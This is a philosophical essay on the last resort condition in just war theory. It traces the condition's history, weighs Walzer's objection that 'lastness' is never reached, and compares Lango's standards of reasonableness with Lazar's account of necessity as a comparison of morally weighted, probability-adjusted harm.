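# Last resort in just war theory and its relation to necessity and proportionality

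## What the last resort condition asks

Just war theory is the part of ethics concerned with when a political community may go to war and how it may fight. It sits between pacifism and realism. Pacifists hold that no plausible moral theory could license the horrors of war. Realists, in this debate, hold that morality does not apply once the fighting starts. Just war theorists think some wars can be right and try to work out which. Few philosophers find realism convincing, according to Seth Lazar's *War* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lazar takes the pacifist challenge more seriously and allows that there may be no justified wars.

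Theorists divide the subject in two. *Jus ad bellum* covers the decision to go to war, and *jus in bello* covers conduct within it. Last resort is a condition on the decision to go to war, one of six that most modern accounts include:

- Just cause: the war responds to the right kind of wrong, such as aggression or mass killing.
- Legitimate authority: whoever starts the war has the standing to do so, which on the usual view means a state.
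- Right intention: the state aims at the just cause and does not use it as a pretext.
- Reasonable prospect of success: the war has a good enough chance of achieving its aim.
- Proportionality: the harm the war does is not excessive in relation to the good it achieves or the evil it averts.
- Last resort: no suitable alternative to war remains.

Theorists agree less on how the six conditions fit together than on the list itself. Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012), in their survey *The Ethics of War. Part II*, note the widely accepted view that a war must satisfy all six to be just. Lazar argues instead that only proportionality and last resort, which he equates with necessity, are strictly required, because a war that fails the other tests might still be the least awful thing a state can do. A country with little chance of victory, for example, may be right to fight if every other course is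 worse. The other conditions still affect the strength of the case for war, since a just cause supplies weighty reasons for fighting and a lack of authority adds a reason against. The theologian James Childress, in *Just-War Theories* (1978), had already counted five ways of using the list, from treating each condition as indispensable to treating them all as rules of thumb. A war begun too early is unjust, however good its cause, if every condition is indispensable, but starting too early is only one consideration against the war if the conditions are rules of thumb.

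### Necessity and proportionality

Suppose that someone is trying to murder you. Killing the attacker would be proportionate, since the harm is not excessive when your own life is at stake. But if you could stop the attacker just as surely by knocking them out, killing them would be unnecessary and therefore wrong, even though it would still be proportionate.

In their simplest form, proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive in relation to the good achieved or evil averted, and necessity permits a harm only if no less harmful option would serve well enough. Lazar traces both to the idea that harm is, with few exceptions, bad in itself, so anyone who causes it needs a reason that justifies all of it. The need to stop a murderer does not justify the extra harm of killing him if a non-lethal blow would stop him.

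We usually judge proportionality by comparing the harmful act with what would happen if we did nothing to stop the threat, though exactly which baseline to use is a problem in itself. We judge necessity by comparing the act with other ways of dealing with the threat. If the only alternative to war is submission, the two comparisons coincide. Lazar points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* that asking whether war is the last resort is then the same as asking whether it is proportionate.

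Objections from last resort and from proportionality are usually distinct, as two cases in Begby and colleagues show. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, Western governments arguably had just cause to intervene, but the objection from proportionality was that intervention risked a nuclear war that could have killed millions across Europe. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, many critics accepted that there was a just cause but argued that negotiations and sanctions should be given more time. That objection appealed to last resort and did not depend on the war being disproportionate.

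### Weighing the harms

Both comparisons require adding up morally weighted harm, which is harm counted more or less heavily depending on who suffers it and how it comes about. Counting deaths alone would leave out these differences. Most people think that killing is worse than failing to save, and that killing on purpose is worse than killing as a foreseen side effect. Many would also let a government give some extra weight to the lives of its own citizens, though others reject this.

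The weight given to a harm depends largely on whether the person who suffers it is liable to it. A person is liable to a harm if, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to suffer it, so that inflicting it does not wrong them. The standard example is a would-be murderer. Soldiers are a harder case. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), still the central work in the field, that all combatants lose their right to life simply by fighting. Jeff McMahan and other critics replied that posing a threat cannot be enough. The Kurdish fighters who went to rescue Yazidis from genocide by the Islamic State threatened their enemies, but they did not forfeit their right to life by doing so. These critics hold that people become liable by being responsible for a *wrongful* threat.

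That repair leads to what Lazar calls the responsibility dilemma. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable, then many civilians on the unjust side are liable too, since they vote, pay taxes and work in war industries. If liability requires a great deal of responsibility, then many soldiers on that side are not liable either, because they contribute almost nothing to the fighting. There is no agreed threshold, and so no agreed set of weights. Two people can therefore accept the same definition of last resort and still disagree about whether a particular war meets it.

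Governments must also make these judgements before they know how things will turn out. The usual remedy is to use expected harm. If an option might lead to harms *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its expected harm is *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …, the average of the possible harms weighted by their probabilities. One calculates the expected threat in the same way, assuming nobody acts and including the chance that the threat never materialises. Lazar warns that this simple approach ignores a number of problems that theorists have barely examined. But it does judge the choice by what a government could know at the time, so a failed negotiation does not prove that war was necessary all along.

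A hypothetical case shows how much the weights can matter. A militia has begun killing villagers in a neighbouring country. If nobody acts, there is a 50% chance that it will kill 20,000 more, which gives 10,000 expected deaths. Armed intervention would certainly stop it, but would kill 3,600 militiamen and 400 villagers caught in the fighting. Mediation would reduce the chance of the massacre to 10%, leaving 2,000 expected deaths.

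If every death counts equally, intervention is proportionate, with 4,000 deaths against 10,000, but it looks unnecessary because mediation does better. If the militiamen are liable and their deaths count for a quarter as much as a villager's, the weighted harm of intervention falls to 1,300, below the 2,000 for mediation. If villagers whom the intervening army kills also count three times as heavily as villagers it fails to save, intervention rises to 2,100 and mediation is again better. The ranking therefore depends on weights that nobody has proved correct.

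### How the condition entered the list

The idea behind last resort long predates its inclusion among the six conditions. In *On Duties* (44 BC), Cicero wrote that disputes can be settled by discussion or by force. He thought discussion was proper to human beings and force to animals, so we may use force only when discussion is not open to us. He also reported a rule from the fetial code, the Roman religious law on war, that no war was just without a prior demand for satisfaction or a warning, and a formal declaration. The rule is procedural, but a demand gives the other side a chance to settle, so Roman law already required a state to try something, however perfunctory, before it fought.

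The medieval theory that later writers started from has no last resort condition. Thomas Aquinas wrote in the thirteenth century that a just war requires the authority of a sovereign, a just cause and a right intention. James Turner Johnson, a historian of the tradition, argues in *Just War, As It Was and Is* (First Things) that last resort, overall proportionality and reasonable hope of success are comparatively recent additions, though he finds it unclear exactly when they were added. An earlier scholar, John Eppstein, credited last resort to the Neoscholastics, the Catholic theologians of the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries who built on Aquinas, but Johnson thinks the texts Eppstein cited do not clearly show this.

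The work of Francisco de Vitoria, the best known of those theologians, supports Johnson on the list itself. In *On the Law of War*, a lecture of 19 June 1539, Vitoria asked four questions: whether Christians may make war at all, who has the authority to do so, what counts as a just cause, and what one may do to the enemy. An older English version, *The Second Relectio*, arranges the lecture under sixty headings, none of which is last resort.

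Yet similar reasoning appears under other headings. Vitoria asked whether a man under attack may strike back if he could run away instead. One authority he cited said no, because everyone who defends himself must do as little harm as possible to his assailant. This is nearly the modern necessity condition, but Vitoria did not insist on it. He thought one could safely follow the jurist Bartolus, who saw no duty to flee, since being forced to flee itself wrongs the victim. Elsewhere he was stricter. A city or a duke, who would normally lack the authority to start a war, may do so if the king will not act and there is "no other adequate means of self-defense". Vitoria uses the absence of alternatives here to determine who may fight, not as a general test for every war.

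Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist, came closer in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He devoted a chapter to *Precautions Against Rashly Engaging in War, Even Upon Just Grounds*, and its summary includes the rule that war is "not to be undertaken, but from necessity". But in Neff's edition (2013), where the chapter is titled *Warnings not to undertake war rashly, even for just causes*, Grotius begins by conceding that the subject does not seem to belong in a book about the law of war, since it concerns what other virtues recommend. A ruler who ignored the advice would be acting badly, though not necessarily without right.

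By the later twentieth century last resort had become a separate condition. Childress listed it as one in 1978, and his justification for it owed little to Aquinas. He started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which always counts but which a weightier duty may override. We have such a duty not to kill. A just war overrides it for the sake of another duty, such as protecting the innocent, but war cannot override it if the just aim is achievable by other means. Childress added that a state need not attempt measures that it has no reasonable expectation will succeed. He also traced the demand for a formal declaration of war partly to last resort, since an ultimatum or a declaration is a final attempt at persuasion before force. The Catholic Catechism of 1997 requires that other means of ending the aggression be "shown to be impractical or ineffective", and it calls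 this one of the traditional elements of just war doctrine.

Johnson objects to that word "traditional", and the evidence from Aquinas, Vitoria and Grotius gives him a good case. He would keep last resort as a matter of prudence, to help a ruler who already has justice on his side judge whether fighting is wise. Childress thinks a war that ignores a workable alternative is wrong, because nothing has overridden the duty not to kill. The history cannot settle that disagreement, since a condition can be recent and still be correct. Before Johnson wrote this essay, Childress complained that Johnson gave few arguments for treating the classic version as the standard and everything later as decline, and the complaint still seems fair.

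Most philosophers now accept the last resort condition. In *The Condition of Last Resort*, Suzanne Uniacke describes it as a basic element of just war theory for both traditional and revisionist writers. Revisionists, such as McMahan, reject much of Walzer's account. In *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* (2015), Eamon Aloyo quotes endorsements of the condition from both camps and one from President Obama.

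Just war theorists do not all endorse the same last resort condition. The version that Begby and colleagues describe as usual requires a state to have first exhausted its options short of war. The version in Lazar's list requires that there be no less harmful way to achieve the just cause. A government that had tried no alternative to war, but had excellent evidence that none would work, would meet only the second requirement.

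Philosophers hold four main views of the last resort condition. The exhaustion reading permits a state to go to war only after it has tried peaceful means and they have failed. Philosophers who equate last resort with necessity adopt a comparative reading, which requires only that war compare well enough with the alternatives, whether or not they have been tried. Thomas Hurka holds that necessity derives from proportionality, because it compares a war's balance of benefit and harm with that of each alternative. Aloyo argues that last resort should be dropped from the just war conditions because proportionality already covers everything in it that matters morally.

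## The view that peaceful means must first be tried, and the objection that something always remains to try

In its strictest form, the exhaustion reading requires that every peaceful means be tried and fail before a state goes to war. A government facing an aggressor would first have to try negotiation, mediation, sanctions, threats and anything else it could think of. Aloyo quotes the philosopher Helen Frowe, who gives this strict version as a standard account of last resort, and James Pattison, who writes on humanitarian intervention and says that people often read the condition this literally.

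### The case for trying peace first

Anyone who starts a war knows that it will kill people, many of whom will have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. A government that tries mediation and fails has usually lost only some time. If either course might achieve the same aim, it seems reckless to begin with war, which cannot be undone.

Lango (2014) argues in *The Ethics of Armed Conflict* that those who propose war bear a burden of proof that those who propose talks do not. War regularly breaches our duty not to gravely violate other people's basic human rights, while talking ordinarily does not. A government considering force should therefore presume that it must not use it until it can show otherwise. The most convincing evidence would be a record of failed peaceful attempts.

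The case for trying peaceful means first is strongest against preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival because the rival may become dangerous later. In *No Strikes* (The New Republic, 2002), Walzer observed that the danger in such cases is distant and speculative, while the costs of the war are "near, certain, and usually terrible". Diplomacy might remove the danger, or the threatened state might match its rival's weapons or find allies. The contrast is much less sharp when a massacre is already under way, because then the harm from waiting is near and certain too.

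The United Nations Charter contains a looser version of this ordering. As Lango sets it out, the parties to a dangerous dispute must "first of all" seek a peaceful settlement. If they fail, the Security Council may turn to measures such as economic sanctions, and after that to force. But the Council may authorise force when the milder measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it can skip a measure it expects to fail, which the strict exhaustion reading does not allow.

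### Walzer's objection

Walzer shares the worry about starting wars too early, but he rejects the idea of a last resort. In a passage from *Arguing About War* (2004) that Aloyo and Lango both quote, he argues that we can never reach "lastness" or, if we can, that we could never know we had. A year earlier, in *The New York Review of Books*, he had called lastness a "metaphysical condition" that nobody reaches in real life, because "it is always possible to do something else, or to do it again".

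If Walzer is right that we never reach the last option, a literal reading of the condition forbids every war:

1. A war is permissible only if the state has already tried every peaceful alternative.
2. At any moment before the war begins, there is some peaceful alternative that the state has not tried.
3. So there is no moment at which the state has tried every peaceful alternative.
4. So there is no moment at which the war is permissible.

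The conclusion follows from the premises, so whether the strict reading is tenable depends on the second one. That premise is easy to defend if repeated attempts count as new alternatives. A state that has negotiated for thirty days without result has not tried negotiating for thirty-one, and after thirty-one days it will not have tried thirty-two. It could also change the mediator, the venue or the offer. The argument doesn't depend on who is in the right, so it restrains an invaded country, which could always send another envoy, as much as the invader.

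A supporter of the strict reading might reply that repeated attempts do not count, and draw up a finite list of peaceful means. Aloyo imagines a state that goes through such a list in a few hours, from diplomacy to sanctions on key individuals to comprehensive sanctions. The state would have tried everything on the list without giving any of it a chance to work, since most policies take time. Supporters of the strict reading therefore have to specify how long each attempt should last, and if an attempt can always continue a little longer, something still always remains to try.

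Walzer's second point is that even if the list of peaceful means is finite and a state has tried them all, its diplomats cannot be sure that they have overlooked nothing. So if some wars do satisfy the last-resort condition, no government can tell which ones. This rules out every war only if a state may not fight unless it can show that it has satisfied the condition. The best argument for the exhaustion reading supplies that premise, because it places the burden of proof on whoever starts the war. Anyone who relies on that argument therefore cannot dismiss Walzer's second point as merely about what we know.

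Walzer treats last resort as a caution to look hard for alternatives, and does not conclude that all wars are wrong. In *So, is this a just war?*, Walzer (2003) complained that lastness is often "merely an excuse for postponing the use of force indefinitely", yet he judged the invasion of Iraq unjust because measures short of full-scale war would almost certainly have disarmed the country. He does not think a state must try every alternative before going to war, but he still thinks it should choose a milder one if it would work.

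### Why a pacifist may accept the result

The strict reading would ban all wars, and most just war theorists take this as proof that it is mistaken. Aloyo argues that pacifism cannot be right, since it would rule out war even where the peaceful options would probably leave more innocent people severely harmed. This argument will not persuade pacifists, who deny that preventing greater harm can ever justify a war. In *Just War*, McMahan describes pacifism as the view that no state may ever go to war and no individual may ever take part in one. Someone who holds that view will think the strict reading is right to rule out every war.

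Peace Science Digest's *War is not the last resort* takes roughly this line. It accepts that no war can satisfy an absolute last resort condition and counts this against war. It adds that people support military action more readily when they aren't told how likely diplomacy is to succeed. A pacifist can also argue that just war theorists who require last resort in the literal sense are unknowingly committed to pacifism.

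Still, the argument gives pacifism little support. None of its four steps involves killing. With "amputation" in place of "war", the same reasoning forbids a surgeon to remove a gangrenous leg, since there is always another drug to try or another day to wait. Because the argument would rule out anything we applied it to, it doesn't show what is wrong with war in particular. Pacifists do better to argue from the scale of the killing or the merits of the alternatives. Pattison examines those merits at length, and concludes in *The Alternatives, Just War Theory, and Pacifism* that there is more to be said for the alternatives than it often seems. He grants that this appears to strengthen the case for pacifism, though he thinks his analysis also challenges it.

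### The option nobody knew about

Lazar, in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), raises a related problem about self-defence. A man at his desk shoots and kills a woman who is about to kill him. A hidden button under the desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them, but he did not know about it and nobody could have expected him to. If we judge by all the facts, he did not need to kill her.

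Lazar thinks that almost every real case of defensive killing resembles the hidden-button case, because where a defender can shoot an attacker dead, a precise enough shot would almost always disable her without killing her. If necessity depends on all the facts, killing in self-defence or in war will almost never be permissible, which Lazar calls "a very short route to pacifism".

Lazar's point is in one way more troubling than Walzer's. Walzer's untried option may be hopeless, since the thirty-first day of talks may go exactly like the first thirty. But we cannot answer Lazar by saying that states need not try hopeless alternatives, because his unknown option would have worked.

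Lazar's own answer is that we should judge defenders by the evidence available to them, asking whether a reasonable person with that evidence could have averted the threat at less risk of morally weighted harm. A defender may know that attackers can sometimes be stopped without being killed, but not know how to stop this attacker that way. A similar reply can be made to Walzer. A foreign minister may feel certain that some wording would satisfy the other side, but she cannot offer it until she knows what it is.

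The danger is that a government could avoid finding alternatives by not looking for them. Lazar leaves open what counts as available evidence, but the standard should presumably be stricter for a foreign ministry with months to prepare than for someone with seconds to save his own life.

### Limiting the alternatives

Most just war theorists who want states to try peaceful means first no longer require them to try every alternative, only those with a reasonable chance of success. Aloyo cites A. J. Coates, McMahan and Larry May as supporters of this version. Coates holds that last resort requires "the exhaustion of effective alternatives to war", so a state has no duty to impose sanctions that will not work.

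This change removes the most obvious fault in the strict reading. Aloyo's example is the civil war in Syria. Sanctions against Bashar al-Assad's government were unlikely, on their own, to end the war or the atrocities in the short or medium term. The strict reading would have required outside powers to impose them before using force, losing time in which they might have saved lives. The change also blocks the argument that the condition forbids every war. Even if some untried alternative always remains, it may not have a reasonable chance of success.

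The philosophers whom Aloyo groups together differ on what chance of success is reasonable for a peaceful alternative. McMahan thinks it wrong to fight if there is an "equally effective but peaceful means". May, in *Aggression and Crimes Against Peace*, likewise requires only the "least violent and equally efficacious means, time permitting". Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, preferred measures short of war whenever they offered "similar or nearly similar effectiveness". Suppose that war has an 80% chance of achieving the just cause and sanctions have a 60% chance. Coates would probably count the sanctions as effective and require them. McMahan's and May's formulas would not require them, because they are less effective than war. Walzer's would require them only if a 60% chance is close enough to 80% to count as "nearly similar".

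Each way of drawing the line has a problem. If the peaceful means must be *equally* effective, a state could ignore mediation with a 79% chance of success and go to war because war has an 80% chance. A fixed threshold avoids this but is arbitrary. Lazar describes a defender who can disarm his attacker with a 0.5 chance of saving himself, or shoot her dead with a 0.9 chance. If the threshold is 0.5, he must try to disarm her and accept a 0.5 chance of dying, but if it is 0.6, he may kill her. Lazar allows that a standard such as "reasonable prospects of success" may be a useful rule of thumb, but he wants a deeper account of where to draw the line.

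Supporters of the reasonable-chance version also hold that each alternative must be tried for a reasonable time, but no longer. A state that gives sanctions only an afternoon to work has not met this requirement. The limit also answers Walzer's remark that one can always "do it again", since a state that has negotiated for a year without success need not continue merely because it could.

Setting a reasonable time limit on peaceful means requires an estimate of the harm that waiting would do. Two months of talks about a disputed fishing ground may do almost no harm, but thousands of people may die if a massacre continues while talks go on for that long. Delay can also make a later war worse, because an opponent under sanctions may use the time to arm. Coates cites Churchill's argument that the states opposed to Hitler might have avoided a great war if they had risked a small one earlier.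 Even a well-chosen time limit does not answer Aloyo's main complaint, that a peaceful measure can succeed and still kill more innocent people than a war would.

### Lango's standards

An older formula, from William O'Brien, is that a state should exhaust "every reasonable peaceful alternative". Lango tries to say what "reasonable" means here. On his account, nobody may pursue a goal by military action if it is reasonable to pursue that goal by nonmilitary measures. We must presume that a nonmilitary measure is reasonable until we have proved that it is not, and we can prove this in any one of three ways:

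- Impracticality: the measure would not achieve the goal.
- Disproportionality: the grievous harms of the measure would outweigh its benefits.
- Awfulness: the measure would be substantially more awful than the military action.

Lango also sets standards for the proof. The government must describe the alternative in enough detail for others to assess it, and its evidence must be "clear and convincing". American courts use that phrase for a standard above the balance of probabilities but below proof beyond reasonable doubt. A government that meets all these standards must still satisfy the other just war principles before it has the right to fight.

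The impracticality standard serves the same purpose as the reasonable-chance test, but it requires a government to try peaceful means when it is uncertain whether they will work. To rule out sanctions, a government needs clear and convincing evidence that they will fail, not just doubt that they will succeed. Lango gives no figure for how small a chance of success counts as failure, so the threshold problem remains.

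The awfulness standard deals with peaceful measures that succeed but do terrible harm. Suppose that sanctions would save 10,000 lives but kill 3,000 people, while a limited air campaign would save the same 10,000 and kill 300. The sanctions are practical, and their benefits outweigh their harms, but they are far more awful than the air campaign, so a government need not try them first. Lango presumes that there is a threshold above which a measure counts as "substantially" more awful, but he does not say where it lies.

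In other respects Lango asks for more than most theorists do. His nonmilitary measures include civil disobedience and other nonviolent action that needs no cooperation from the opponent, and he applies the principle to revolutionaries as well as states. He also includes threats of force, so a state may have to threaten war before going to war. He thinks the principle binds even states that have no just cause. For example, he thinks China has no just cause for attacking Taiwan but would still have to negotiate first. McMahan, by contrast, holds that the question of necessity arises only once there is a just cause, because a war is not justified at all by being necessary for an unjust aim.

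Lango's principle also applies during the fighting. At each critical point, the government must prove again that negotiation would be unreasonable. If it cannot, it must stop fighting, even if it is winning.

Lango illustrates the standards with an imagined Security Council debate over Darfur, in western Sudan. In March 2004 all the members agree that there is a just cause for armed intervention to stop genocide, but that nobody can yet prove that negotiations would be unreasonable. By April 2005 the peace talks have stalled, and the International Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, reports that 10,000 or more people may be dying each month. The members who favour intervention still concede that they cannot prove the talks will fail, but argue that further talks would be substantially more awful than a targeted intervention. Their opponents deny that there is clear and convincing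 evidence of this. In his example, the two sides compromise on a no-fly zone while negotiations continue.

Both camps accept the same standards and the same death toll, but they disagree partly over a forecast and partly over a moral question. The negotiators are failing to prevent these deaths, whereas an intervening army would itself kill people. Whether more talking is "more awful" than intervention depends on how much worse it is to kill than to fail to save, and Lango's standards do not settle that.

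The case also makes Lango's demand for clear and convincing evidence look less cautious than it first seems. If there is a 60% chance that the talks will fail and that intervention would save far more people than it killed, the evidence is probably not clear and convincing, so the presumption against force holds and the talks go on. This is sensible for a preventive war, but harder to defend when thousands of people are dying each month. Lango bases the presumption on how destructive armed conflict is, and here waiting is very destructive too.

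### Whether the objection reaches the repaired versions

Walzer's claim that we never reach the last option is right about the strict reading but does not defeat the repaired versions. A state can exhaust the alternatives if it has to try only the promising ones, each for a limited time. In some disputes a promising alternative may always remain, and war would then be wrong, as anyone who accepts the condition should expect.

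His claim that we could never *know* we had reached the end is harder to answer. Lango requires proof that each alternative is unreasonable, and nobody can prove this about a proposal that nobody has thought of. If "each" includes every possible alternative, no government can ever meet the burden of proof, and the requirement again amounts to pacifism. Lango's demand for detail suggests a solution, because an alternative that no one can describe is not yet a plan anyone could carry out. The sensible reading is that a government must show that the alternatives a diligent search would have found are unreasonable.

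This is close to Lango's starting criterion, which a United Nations panel on threats to security proposed in 2004. The panel asked whether every non-military option had been "explored, with reasonable grounds for believing that other measures will not succeed". Someone might object that one can always explore a little longer, but exploring takes time, as negotiating does, and the harm of delay limits how long either should continue.

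The word "reasonable" is still vague, which is a real weakness but a different one from the one Walzer identifies. Lango points out that criminal law relies on the same word when it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt or asks how a reasonable person would have acted. Courts reach verdicts without setting a numerical threshold. But the accused does not decide what was reasonable, whereas a government considering war usually does. If it wants a war, it can set a low threshold and an early deadline, then claim that war is a last resort.

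The repaired versions also require less actual trying. In Lango's version, a government may skip a measure if it has good enough evidence that the measure would fail, and before going to war it must try only the measures it cannot prove unreasonable. Henry Shue, in *Last Resort and Proportionality*, drops the sequence and takes last resort to mean that war must be the least evil means of resistance. Shue's version avoids Walzer's objection because it has no last option for a state to reach, but it also no longer requires a state to try anything before it fights.

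## The view that last resort is the necessity condition applied to war

Uniacke (2023), in *In Defence of Necessity*, lists Shue with McMahan and Lazar among the philosophers who regard last resort as a necessity condition, and she defends a version of the view. On this view, war meets the condition if nothing less harmful would deal well enough with the wrong the state faces. The state need not have tried the alternatives in sequence, and a record of failed talks and sanctions is at most evidence that the condition is met.

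We then need to know what "well enough" means, which the simple definition of necessity doesn't specify. Lazar tries to answer this in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*. He works out his answer for a single defender facing a single attacker before he turns to states, because the simple definition fails even in that case.

### From least harm to least weighted risk

Lazar starts from the simple definition, on which a harm is necessary if and only if the defender cannot avert the threat by inflicting less harm on the attacker. This definition ignores harm to everyone else. Suppose that a shot to the attacker's arm and a shot to her leg would both stop her and would hurt her equally, but the shot to the leg might also hit a bystander. The defender should obviously aim at the arm. Lazar argues that this is not just because the risk to the bystander would be disproportionate. If the defender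 is protecting nine other people as well as himself, that risk may well be proportionate, but taking it is still wrong when a shot to the arm would save the same ten people. So necessity has to take account of harm to anyone.

Those harms cannot all count equally, though. In an example from McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense*, a victim can stop a culpable attacker either by breaking his arm or by a means that leaves him unhurt but breaks a bystander's finger. She should break the arm, even though a broken finger is the smaller injury, because the attacker is liable to that harm and the bystander is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a defender may harm someone who is not liable only if doing so prevents something substantially worse. The attacker's interests still count. McMahan thinks that if either would save her, a victim should give a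 bystander a painful bruise rather than kill the man who is trying to murder her. Lazar therefore replaces "less harm" with "less morally weighted harm".

The next change concerns what the defender knows. Lazar adds two cases to that of the hidden button, and luck decides the outcome in both. In one, a defender shoots his attacker in the leg to spare her life, but the bullet severs an artery and she dies. A shot to the head would have lodged in her skull without killing her. In the other, a defender throws a grenade at an attacker who is standing next to a bystander, although he could have shot the attacker instead. By a fluke, the attacker and the bystander both survive. If we judge by the results, the shot to the leg was unnecessary and the grenade was the right choice. Lazar thinks we should judge by the risks that a reasonable person would have seen, which reverses both verdicts.

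After these changes, a harm is necessary if and only if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence could not avert the threat by risking a smaller amount of morally weighted harm.

### Why a threshold of success fails

That definition still treats each option as either able to avert the threat or not, regardless of how likely it is to succeed. In Lazar's example, a defender can disarm his attacker, which would break her rib and has a 0.5 chance of success, or shoot her dead, which has a 0.9 chance. Disarming her can avert the threat and risks less harm, so the definition requires it, and would still require it if its chance of success were only 0.1.

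Lazar tries to derive the threshold from proportionality, because a fixed minimum, like the "reasonable chance" in the version of last resort that Aloyo describes, would be arbitrary. The defender may aim for the best chance of survival he can get without doing disproportionate harm, but he must use the least harmful means that gives him at least that chance. Killing a would-be murderer for a 0.9 chance of survival is probably proportionate, and disarming her offers only 0.5, so he may kill her.

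Now suppose disarming the attacker has a 0.85 chance of success. Killing her has a 0.9 chance, so the rule still lets the defender kill her rather than break her rib, to gain an extra 0.05. An attacker's life may count for less than her victim's, but surely not that much less. The rule has a similar problem with bystanders. Suppose the attacker threatens two people and will use a bystander as a shield if the defender shoots. If saving two lives makes the risk to the bystander proportionate, the rule permits shooting whenever it has even a slight advantage over disarming.

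McMahan, working independently of Lazar, illustrates the same problem with a case in which ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A rescuer can kill all ten attackers, with a 99% chance of saving all 100 people, or kill just one attacker, with a 100% chance of saving them, but also kill two innocent bystanders as a side effect. Both options seem proportionate. Under a rule that puts the chance of success first, the rescuer should choose the option that kills the bystanders. But a 1% chance of losing 100 people amounts to one expected death, and the rescuer would be killing two innocent people to avoid it. McMahan concludes, plausibly, that the rescuer must accept the slightly lower chance of success.

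The rule could require a *similar* chance of success instead of an equal one, much as international law does when armed forces choose between military objectives. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them to attack whichever objective of similar advantage will do least harm to civilians. Lazar grants that this is an improvement, but the rule still needs a cutoff for similarity. Suppose killing an attacker has a 0.9 chance of success and a gap of up to 0.1 counts as similar. The defender must then disarm her if disarming has a 0.8 chance of success, but may kill her if it has a 0.79 chance. Walzer's phrase "similar or nearly similar effectiveness" has the same defect.

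### The test Lazar settles on

Lazar concludes that no cut-off will work, because we have to weigh the harm an option inflicts together with its chance of success. On his final definition, we compare an option with every less harmful alternative. The option is unnecessary if, in any of these comparisons, a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that the extra harm it can be expected to avert does not justify the extra harm it risks inflicting.

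Harm to the defender counts as well. Suppose disarming the attacker is as likely to work as shooting her but will break the defender's arm. The question is then whether saving him from a broken arm justifies killing her rather than breaking her rib.

Lazar illustrates the test by reducing each option to two numbers, [harm inflicted, harm averted], with moral weights and probabilities already included. If the options are [10, 10] and [11, 10], the second inflicts one more unit of harm and averts no more, so the extra unit is pointless and the option fails both Lazar's test and the simple definition. If the options are [10, 10] and [15, 14], the simple definition does not apply, because it assumes that the options are equally effective. The second option fails Lazar's test because it inflicts five extra units of harm to avert four, so one unit achieves nothing.

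Both options that fail also inflict more harm than they avert, so they would be disproportionate even if nothing else were available. (Lazar argues that if the defender has at least one proportionate option, any option that passes his test is also proportionate.) A pair such as [5, 10] and [10, 14] separates necessity from proportionality more clearly. Either option would be proportionate if it were the only one, but the second inflicts five more units of harm than the first to avert four more.

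Calling this test "necessity" may seem odd, because hardly any defensive act is necessary in the ordinary sense that we cannot do without it. Something else might always have worked. Lazar answers that his test keeps the ordinary meaning of *unnecessary* harm, which is harm that serves no purpose. Still, the subtraction makes the test look more exact than it is. Lazar himself calls the comparison an "unstructured tradeoff", and people who disagree about how much an attacker's life counts will assign different numbers to the same act.

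### Why more than one option can pass

Lazar imagines a defender who can shoot his attacker, behead her with a samurai sword, or do nothing and die. Shooting is more likely to work than the sword. Both ways of killing her pass the test when compared with doing nothing, because saving his life justifies the harm. The test doesn't compare shooting with beheading, because neither is less harmful.

Lazar then adds a fourth option, disarming her, which would break her arm and is exactly as likely to work as the sword. The figures in this table are invented, but they fit his description.

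| Option | Harm inflicted | Harm averted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | No harm to justify |
| Disarm | 1 | 5 | Passes |
| Behead | 4 | 5 | Fails, because it inflicts 3 more units than disarming and averts no more |
| Shoot | 4 | 9 | Passes, because it inflicts 3 more units than disarming and averts 4 more |

Shooting and disarming both pass Lazar's test. Shooting has the better balance of harm averted over harm inflicted, by five units to four, but the defender may still choose to disarm her if he is reluctant to kill. The test rules out options that do unjustified extra harm and leaves the defender free to choose among the rest.

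McMahan thinks the condition should select the morally best option, or options if several are equally good. But he too leaves the victim some choice. If she can avoid being killed either by killing her attacker or by letting him break both her legs, he thinks she may do either. He suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her may not choose to let the attacker break her legs.

Governments are usually in the third party's position, since ministers who choose a gentler but riskier policy mainly endanger other people's lives. So the freedom that Lazar gives his defender probably shrinks when the defender is a state. The test is also too lenient. Before disarming became possible, it allowed the defender to use the sword even though shooting would have done the same harm with a better chance of success. We might forgive someone for taking that risk with his own life, but a general who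 picks the less effective of two equally bloody plans has done something wrong. The test permits his choice because it compares each plan only with less harmful ones.

### Comparing war with diplomacy

In his *War* entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar says that last resort "is identical to in bello necessity", the condition that soldiers use the least harmful means feasible. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, likewise notes that the traditional theory applies necessity both to the war itself and to each act within it. Just as a commander compares different ways of taking a bridge, a government compares going to war with its other strategies for dealing with the enemy, which Lazar says include the various ways it could submit.

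The condition also applies after a war has begun. In *Israel's War Against Gazans*, McMahan (2025) holds that necessity and proportionality apply to continuing a war as well as starting one, and argues that Israel's war in Gaza violated both conditions. He was replying to Simon Lucas, who had disputed an earlier version of the argument.

Lazar considers a state that could use diplomacy instead of going to war. If diplomacy is less harmful and at least as likely to avert the threat, war is not a last resort. If diplomacy is less harmful but also less likely to work, the answer depends on whether the reduction in expected harm is large enough to require the state to accept the lower chance of success. If it isn't, war is a last resort, even though diplomacy might have worked.

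Suppose an invading army will kill 20,000 people unless it is stopped. War has a 90% chance of stopping it and would inflict weighted harm equal to 5,000 deaths. Talks have a 60% chance and would harm nobody. War can then be expected to avert 18,000 deaths and talks 12,000. War meets the necessity condition because the 6,000 additional deaths it is expected to avert outweigh the harm it inflicts. If talks had a 70% chance, they could be expected to avert 14,000 deaths. The same war would then fail the condition, because it would inflict harm equal to 5,000 deaths to avert only 4,000 more than talks.

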